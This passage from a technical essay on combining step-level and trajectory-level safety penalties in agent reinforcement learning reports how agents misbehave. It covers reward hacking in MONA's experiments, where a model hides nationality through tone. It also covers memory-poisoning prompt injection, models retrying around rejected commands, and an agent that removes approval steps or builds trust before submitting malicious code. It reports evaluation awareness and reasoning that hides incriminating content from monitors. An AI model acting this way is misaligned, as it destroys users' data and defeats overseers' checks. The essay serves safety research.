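StepGuard's data comes closer, since it was drawn from a pool in which about 8% of the examples involve attacks that chain several tools. But the matched examples keep the history fixed and change the call. To teach a judge about the leak, they would have to show the same email after different histories, once after the agent has read the customer list and once after it has read a public price list. The method also discards any plan that doesn't have exactly one unsafe step.

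StepGuard's errors suggest that it still has trouble with risk that is spread over several steps. Zheng and colleagues classified all 575 of its mistakes in their tests. Of the 268 unsafe cases it missed, 47 involved this kind of risk. Of its 307 false alarms, the largest group was 134 legitimate uses of sensitive tools. A penalty based on StepGuard's verdicts would therefore punish some ordinary reads of the customer list and miss some leaks.

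Both judges were built as guards that check calls before they run, and neither paper used its judge to train an agent. *ToolSafe* notes that its agent and guard learned separately, and leaves joint training to future work. The Hugging Face model card for *AgentDoG-Step*, a guard trained with StepGuard's recipe, describes it as a monitoring component. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) did use a related guard, which judges complete trajectories, as a reward to train agents in simulated environments, and reports that they became safer without losing general ability. That is evidence for training on a trajectory-level judge, but not for training on history-aware verdicts on single calls, which harmful sequences of harmless calls would require.

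### Which call should pay

Once a judge recognizes the leak, the designer still has to decide where to apply the penalty. Suppose λ = 1, and the agent reads the customer list in 100 rollouts and emails it to an outsider in five of them.

Penalizing only the email puts the whole penalty on the call that completed the leak and none on the 95 legitimate reads. Penalizing the read instead would be a mistake, because the agent would learn to read the list slightly less often but would not be discouraged from sending it after reading it. Penalizing all three calls discourages the email as strongly as penalizing it alone, but also adds an average penalty of 0.05 to each read. Penalizing each call by the change in predicted harm gives the read the same average penalty of 0.05, with less noise, and gives the email the other 0.95.

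The last call is usually the best place for the penalty because the agent knows most at that point and can still choose not to act. But the agent doesn't always take the last step. If a scheduled job publishes everything in a folder each night and the agent copies the customer list into that folder, the penalty belongs on the copy. A sensible general rule is to penalize the call that was the agent's last clear chance to prevent the harm. An earlier call also deserves a penalty if it retrieved more data than the task required, for example by reading the full list to look up one address.

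Early calls matter more for guards than for training penalties, because a guard has to act before the data leaves. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes StepShield, a benchmark that scores monitors on how early they detect harm, and ChainWatch, a monitor that matches a sequence of calls to six stages of an attack. ChainWatch is in effect a tracker that uses more than one bit and estimates the current stage as a probability. A training penalty can be applied at the end of the rollout, so identifying the right call matters more than detecting harm early.

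### Keeping later rewards away from the set-up

A penalty on the email does not remove the reward that encouraged the agent to prepare it. If emailing the archive completes the task, GRPO also reinforces reading and compressing the list. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by preventing later rewards from reaching earlier steps. It targets multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

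Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus everything the agent earns afterward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," scores it by

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through approval, so each step has to make sense to the overseer before anyone sees the result. Compressing the customer list would earn approval only if the overseer thought that the task called for it.

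Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions.

| Environment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes tests, then code that has to pass them | Correct but very simple tests, and poor code that passes them | Lower measured reward, but better results on hidden tests |
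| A model summarizes a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Summaries whose tone hints at the nationality | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
| A gridworld agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera | It blocks the camera with a box and scores twice | It pushes in one box |

The loan experiment is the most relevant to step-level penalties, because a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The experiment was designed so that the correct answer always agreed with the applicant's nationality, and agreed with their cash flow 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. Its performance fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, so the step-level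 penalty on mentioning nationality had not stopped the model from using it.

The model learned to hide the information because the later reward for a correct decision was also credited to the summary, not because of the penalty. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still avoided mentioning it and hinted at it through tone.

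The same thing could happen with the tracker. Suppose the tracker drops a file's "private" label when the agent encrypts the file. Rollouts that encrypt the list before sending it avoid the penalty and complete the task, so the shared success reward reinforces the encryption. A strict step-level penalty cannot prevent this, because it does not apply to the encryption call. Under MONA, the encryption would be reinforced only if the overseer approved of it, regardless of the later success.

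MONA has drawbacks. It forgoes any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, including very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In the two language-model experiments, MONA earned less measured reward, as expected, but the lost reward came from behavior the designers did not want. But in the gridworld, when the overseer's estimates were noisy, an agent trained on single steps could fail the intended task. It needed a longer horizon to succeed, which also made it more likely to block the camera. A person or model also has to rate every step, which is a lot of work for an agent that makes 64 calls.

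The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used its result as the approval for the summary. The trained model learned to pass hints to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. Replaying episodes to assign blame for harm would likewise restore the incentive that MONA removes if the replays also gave earlier steps credit for later success.

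MONA also doesn't deal with the final step. Once the archive exists, emailing it may earn the immediate reward for completing the task, so the designer still needs the tracker's penalty there. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred closer monitoring. They recommended MONA only when a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. That exception is more important now that models are far more capable, but the evidence for MONA still comes from two-step tasks and a small gridworld.

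### Sequences split across episodes or agents

With a trajectory-level penalty, nobody has to list the dangerous combination in advance, because the judge reads the whole episode and can assess the read, the compression and the email together. How much this helps depends on the judge's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify complete episodes, it was right 91.8% of the time on one benchmark but 65.9% on ATBench. About half of ATBench's episodes are safe, so guessing would score about 50%. StepGuard scored 71.2% on ATBench.

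Even a perfect judge of single episodes would miss a leak split between two. Suppose that on Monday the agent compresses the customer list and saves it in a shared folder, and on Tuesday, in a new episode, it emails the folder's contents to a contractor. Each episode looks like routine work. The one-bit tracker fails too, because its memory resets to 0 between episodes. A label stored with the file would survive, which is a strong reason to attach the memory to the data instead of the episode.

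*AgentLAB* includes attacks that span more than one episode. In its memory-poisoning cases, text hidden in ordinary emails, code or product pages leads an agent to store false facts about its user's preferences. In a later episode, the agent recalls these false preferences and carries out a request that it would normally refuse. The attacks worked 34.6% to 67.3% of the time, depending on the model. The first episode did no visible harm, so a penalty based on its outcome would have been zero.

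Dividing the work among agents has the same effect. If a coordinating agent asks one helper to compress the list and another to email an archive, neither helper's transcript contains the leak. Attackers already exploit this. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their goal into small, innocent-looking tasks.

To penalize such a sequence, a designer must merge the agents' logs chronologically and run the tracker or the judge on the result. Penalizing the helper that sent the email would train it to treat every attachment as suspect, since nothing available to it showed what was inside. The penalty should fall on the coordinator's instruction to send the archive, because only the coordinator had information about both halves of the sequence.

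Training gives an agent little reason to plan a leak across episodes. GRPO never passes reward from one episode to another, so a successful email on Tuesday does not reinforce Monday's compression. Across episodes, ordinary training is already as short-sighted as MONA. This protection disappears if a developer rewards agents for results that span several episodes, for example to teach them to use long-term memory well.

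## How can both penalties be combined in one training run?

A rule can catch an unchecked deletion when the agent issues the call, but only the end of the episode shows whether the user's data survived. Covering both requires a step-level and a trajectory-level penalty in the same run, and the designer has to divide the rules between them so that each mistake is penalized exactly once.

### Dividing the rules

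A rule belongs at the step level if the tool call and the history before it are enough to decide whether the call breaks the rule. Rules against deleting a directory without first listing its contents and against emailing a file labeled "private" to an outsider both qualify. A rule against turning off backups also qualifies once replays or an incident have shown that doing so is dangerous.

Other harms can be judged only from the whole episode. Data may be missing at the end, or the agent may have left backups off, misreported its work, or refused a task it could have done safely. At least one check of the final state should be independent of the step rules, because it may be the only way to catch harm the rules don't cover. For example, a rule against delete commands would miss an agent that destroys data by overwriting files with zeros.

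The step-level penalty should apply to the tokens of the tool call and its arguments, not to the reasoning before them, because penalizing reasoning that a monitor flags can teach the model to hide it. The trajectory-level penalty goes into the episode's reward. If the designer can trace a loss to one call, they can move the penalty to that call, but they must then remove it from the episode's reward.

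### Adding, gating and taking the worst step

Let $S$ be 1 if the task succeeds, $v_t$ be 1 if call $t$ breaks a step rule, and $L$ be 1 if the episode loses data. Counting all penalties toward one total, whichever tokens they apply to, a designer can add them:

$$T_{\text{add}} = S - \lambda_{\text{step}}\sum_t v_t - \lambda_{\text{traj}}L$$

A gate instead cancels the success reward when the agent does serious harm:

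$$T_{\text{gate}} = S\,(1 - L)$$

Taking the worst step charges only the largest penalty in the episode:

$$T_{\text{worst}} = S - \max\left(\lambda_{\text{step}}\max_t v_t,\ \lambda_{\text{traj}}L\right)$$

With a step-level penalty of 0.5 and a trajectory-level penalty of 1, the totals are:

| Episode | Adding | Gating | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build passes, one unchecked deletion, nothing lost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
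| Build passes, three unchecked deletions, nothing lost | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Build passes, one unchecked deletion, data lost | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Build fails, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build fails, one unchecked deletion, data lost | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Gating works only alongside a penalty that can push the total reward below zero. On its own, it doesn't penalize violations that happen to do no damage, and an agent that is going to fail anyway loses no reward by destroying data.

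Using only the worst step's penalty keeps false alarms from adding up over a long episode, but further violations of the same severity add no penalty. Summing the step penalties penalizes every violation, though in the table three harmless deletions get the same penalty as one that destroys data. A designer can avoid this by halving the step-level penalty with each further violation, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. Each violation still adds to the total, but the total never reaches the penalty of 1 for lost data.

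Adding the two penalties can also count the same harm twice. In the last row, the agent is penalized 0.5 for skipping the check and 1 for the loss that followed. That is reasonable if the 0.5 is for breaking the rule, a penalty the agent in the first row also receives. But if the designer has set the step-level penalty to the expected harm of the call, the same loss is penalized twice. For example, if a deletion has a 10% chance of causing a loss with a penalty of 1, the agent is penalized 0.1 at the call and another 0.1 on average at the end. The designer should then drop one of the penalties, or subtract from the final penalty whatever the agent has already been penalized for that loss. The same problem arises if the instructions for a whole-episode judge repeat the step rules.

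The remaining decision is whether a severe violation should also cancel the success reward. Suppose the agent loses data in a way that no step rule covers, and the build passes. With a trajectory-level penalty of 1 and no gate, it scores 0, the same as an agent that followed the rules and failed. Adding a gate or raising the penalty to 2 would lower its score to −1, but only the gate would remove the incentive to finish the task after the violation.

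A gate makes sense for acts that no completed task could justify, such as disabling a monitoring system. It should depend on an exact check, because a false alarm would erase the whole reward for a task the agent did properly. The other violations can carry additive penalties. With $g_i$ = 1 for a rollout with a severe violation, and $\bar R$ for the group's average reward, the combined design is

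$$R_i = S_i(1-g_i) - \lambda_{\text{traj}}L_i, \qquad A_{i,t} = R_i - \bar R - \lambda_{\text{step}}\,v_{i,t}$$

If the training code also normalizes the scores, it should handle the two parts separately, as in *RLVP*, and apply the penalty sizes afterward.

### The four rollouts again

In the disk-space example, suppose only D's deletion loses data the user needed. The step-level penalty is 0.5, the trajectory-level penalty is 1, and there is no gate. D's reward falls to −1, so the group's average is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. Subtracting this average from a trajectory's reward gives the advantage of every call in that trajectory. The step-level penalty then lowers the advantage of each of the two deletions by 0.5.

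| Rollout | Call 3 | Build | Data lost | Success-only, every call | Combined, other nine calls | Combined, call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | checks the directory | passes | no | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| B | deletes it unchecked | passes | no | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| C | checks the directory | fails | no | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | deletes it unchecked | fails | yes | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.75 |

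Success-only reward didn't push the model toward either deleting or checking. Under the combined design, the pushes on the deletion add up to −1.5 and the pushes on the check add up to +0.5. Half of this difference of 2 comes from the step-level penalties and half from the lost data.

B's deletion still has a positive advantage because the build passed and the deletion happened to do no damage. B's other calls get more credit than before because D's loss lowered the average. If one unchecked deletion in a group succeeded and three others failed and lost data, the successful rollout would have an advantage of 1.5 before the step-level penalty. A penalty above 1.5 would make every unchecked deletion's advantage negative in any group of four, though the model can still learn the rule on average from a smaller penalty.

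The penalty for the loss also falls on the nine harmless calls in D, which each get −1.25 instead of −0.5. If the designer traced the loss to call 3 and moved the whole penalty there, those nine calls would return to −0.5 and the deletion would get −2. The gap between deleting and checking would still be 2, but there would be less noise in the other calls.

### Setting the two sizes

If an unchecked deletion loses data with probability $d$, its average cost under the combined design is $\lambda_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{traj}}d$. Training favors the shortcut on average only if

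$$p_s - p_c > \lambda_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{traj}}\,d$$

In the four rollouts, $d$ is one-half, so the penalties contribute equally. In the more realistic case from earlier, the shortcut raised the pass rate by 20 points and lost data one time in 200. The combined penalty is then 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, which comes almost entirely from the step-level term and easily outweighs the 0.2 gain.

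Without the step-level penalty, the trajectory-level penalty would have to exceed 40. In a group of eight, one rollout that caused a loss would then lower the average by 5 and add 5 to the advantage of each of the other seven, including any that deleted without checking but happened to cause no loss. A moderate step-level penalty on unchecked deletion, a common and recognizable mistake, avoids these swings.

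The trajectory-level penalty matters most for harm that the step rules miss. If no rule covers a harmful route, $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ contributes nothing, and a trajectory-level penalty of 1 is too weak to discourage the route if it rarely causes damage. Such damage is more useful for showing the designer where a new step rule is needed, so the designer should log every episode in which the final check found damage but no rule flagged a call.

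### A layered reward for a coding agent

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with a similar structure, though it is aimed more at good engineering than at safety. The main layer gives a full score only if the agent's fix passes every test the bug had broken and every test that passed before the fix. The second requirement works like a gate on regressions.

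Another layer penalizes faulty output whether or not the task succeeds. The faults include repeated or garbled text, tool calls with missing or wrong parameters, calls placed inside the reasoning, and too many calls at once. A further layer gives failed runs partial credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. A designer who copied this layer for the disk-space task would have to avoid giving D partial credit for space it freed by destroying the user's files.

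Finally, a judge model checks the whole trajectory for faults that depend on context, such as skipping the relevant tests after a fix. The team trained the judge on violations that people had marked in past trajectories. Its reward was the fraction of these violations it found, minus a fixed amount for each false report.

KAT-Coder's training uses PPO instead of GRPO, partly so that a faulty tool call can be penalized without penalizing the whole trajectory. As in *SafeSearch*, earlier turns share some of the penalty. It is unclear from the description of the layers which penalties are applied at the offending turn and which at the end. Several are rates, such as the share of duplicated text, and so can't be attributed to a single call.

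KAT-Coder's critic may receive the final test results and the agent's later turns during training, which could cancel the effect of a safety penalty. If half of rollouts delete without checking at call 3 and incur a penalty of 0.5, an ordinary critic predicts a penalty of 0.25 just before the call, so deleting scores −0.25 and checking scores +0.25. A critic with access to the later deletion predicts the full 0.5, so deleting scores 0. KAT-Coder's reward rose steadily in training, so its critic evidently left enough signal to learn from. But a designer who borrows this method should hide violations from the critic until they happen.

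The report also gives a reason to test the environment before adjusting any penalty. About 16% of early rollouts contained a failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model, and one class of bug corrupted the test verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. Repairs brought the overall error rate below 2%. If only one deletion in 200 destroyed data and a check for lost data were wrong 6% of the time, false alarms would outnumber real losses by more than ten to one.

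### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for not reverting a simulated user's edits. The judge examines the whole rollout because the edits must survive throughout. A program could detect a revert immediately, but the judge can confirm that the edits survived only when the rollout ends. OpenAI does not say which tokens receive the reward.

It makes little difference that OpenAI describes a reward for compliance and not a penalty. A bonus of β for leaving the edits alone equals a constant β minus a penalty of β for reverting them:

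$$\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no revert}] = \beta - \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{revert}]$$

If the bonus applies to the whole rollout, subtracting the group average removes the constant. If it applies only to certain steps, the two could train different behaviors.

A model could earn this reward by never reverting anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training that would prevent this, in which agents had to undo their own changes after long rollouts while protecting the simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier versions on OpenAI's test of destructive actions, and better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at reverting only its own work. But in simulated internal coding sessions, it was more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to treat existing work as its own. Nearly all the additional misbehavior in these sessions was minor, but the increase suggests that what the model learned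 from the training tasks had not fully carried over.

OpenAI had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on finishing the task without overwriting anything. Sol must therefore have finished a larger share than GPT-5.5 of the tasks in which it overwrote nothing. The test concerns changes and data planted in the task environment, so it might not detect the mistake behind the deleted home directories.

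OpenAI's response to those deletions is less well documented. Slashdot reports that Sottiaux said the company was taking steps to reduce the risk. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists an instruction not to reuse system variables, stronger automated checks on risky deletions, and reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. Only the reinforcement learning would change the model's weights, and a search found no statement from OpenAI about it.

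OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident describes training changes in response to that incident, not to the deletions. OpenAI says it is adding alignment reward models across its reinforcement learning to discourage unsafe behavior. It is also setting severity thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run, or fixes it before the next one. The report does not specify whether the reward models score single calls or whole episodes.

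OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning." It adds that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, but it doesn't explain how the grading works. To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past internal Codex tasks:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
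|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Trajectories that showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The drop from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. Awareness of the test doesn't seem to explain it either, since the drop was about 57% among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. A bigger concern is that the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehavior, making the drop look larger than it was.

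Astra also did better than Sol on a test that resembled none of Astra's training environments. OpenAI placed an unauthorized target beside very hard hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. This is some evidence that a penalty on unauthorized actions can generalize, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

| Model | What the judge examines | When it gives its verdict | Which tokens pay |
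|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the user's edits survive the rollout | Final only at the end | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Whether the agent undoes only its own work | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cheating and unauthorized actions | Not stated | Not stated |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Habits by rule, whole trajectories by a judge | At the end, for the judge | Turn-level credit, but not stated for each penalty |

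None of these results can count as evidence for step-level or trajectory-level penalties until the last column is filled in. The Laguna report provides this information in a few words, so disclosing it need not reveal much else.

### What to measure separately

A designer can tell which part of a combined reward has failed by taking separate safety measurements rather than a single score, because different design errors produce different symptoms.

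| Measure | What to count | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Forbidden calls issued, including blocked ones | Blocked calls carry no penalty, or the step-level penalty is smaller than the shortcut's gain |
| Executed violations | Forbidden calls that ran, according to a detector not used in training | The training detector has gaps, or the agent loses less by getting past a block than by being stopped |
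| Delayed harm | Damage that appears when the environment keeps running after the episode | The final check overlooks hazards, or the penalty falls on the call that revealed the harm |
| Composite harm | Harmful sequences of permitted calls | The judge lacks the history, or its memory resets too soon |
| Safe task completion | Tasks finished without a violation | The penalties are too large, or false alarms fall on useful calls |
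| Behavior without the penalty or sandbox | Violations after removing each one | The agent depends on the safeguard and has not learned the rule |

Attempted and executed violations should be counted separately, because a good permission system can make a badly trained agent look safe by blocking its attempts. It is also worth recording what the agent does after a denial. OpenAI started one test just after an automatic reviewer had rejected a command. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An agent that respects one kind of barrier may not respect another, so the training tasks should include several kinds.

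One of Astra's severity-3 flags shows why delayed harm needs its own measure. A user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra enabled every available action for the helper, removed the approval step for each one, and scheduled it to run. The session could end with nothing damaged but a serious hazard in place, and a final check that looked only for missing data would not detect that hazard.

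For composite harm, the test should include sequences that the designer's trackers don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra made legitimate contributions to an outside software project to build trust before submitting malicious code. A judge that sees one call at a time could approve each of those early contributions.

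Measuring safe task completion helps catch an agent that avoids violations by doing little. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol looked slightly worse than GPT-5.5 when scored only on avoiding overwriting, but the two looked equal when the score also counted task completion. If completion falls along with violations, the designer should look at which calls the agent has stopped making. Unchecked deletions should become less common, but a drop in deletions made after a proper check suggests false alarms.

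Removing a safeguard can change which of two designs ranks higher, as it did with the drone filter. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Every task could be completed safely.

| Misaligned outcomes | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Much of Sol's caution depended on the instructions, while Astra behaved almost as well without them. To run the same kind of test on a sandbox, the designer should remove the permission checks inside it but keep the outer isolation that protects real systems.

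To test whether the penalty can be removed, the designer can continue training for a while on task success alone and see whether violations return. If they do, the shortcut still increases reward, and the penalty has to stay for as long as training continues. The designer should also test the agent where nothing suggests it is being graded, which is becoming difficult. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence of alignment.
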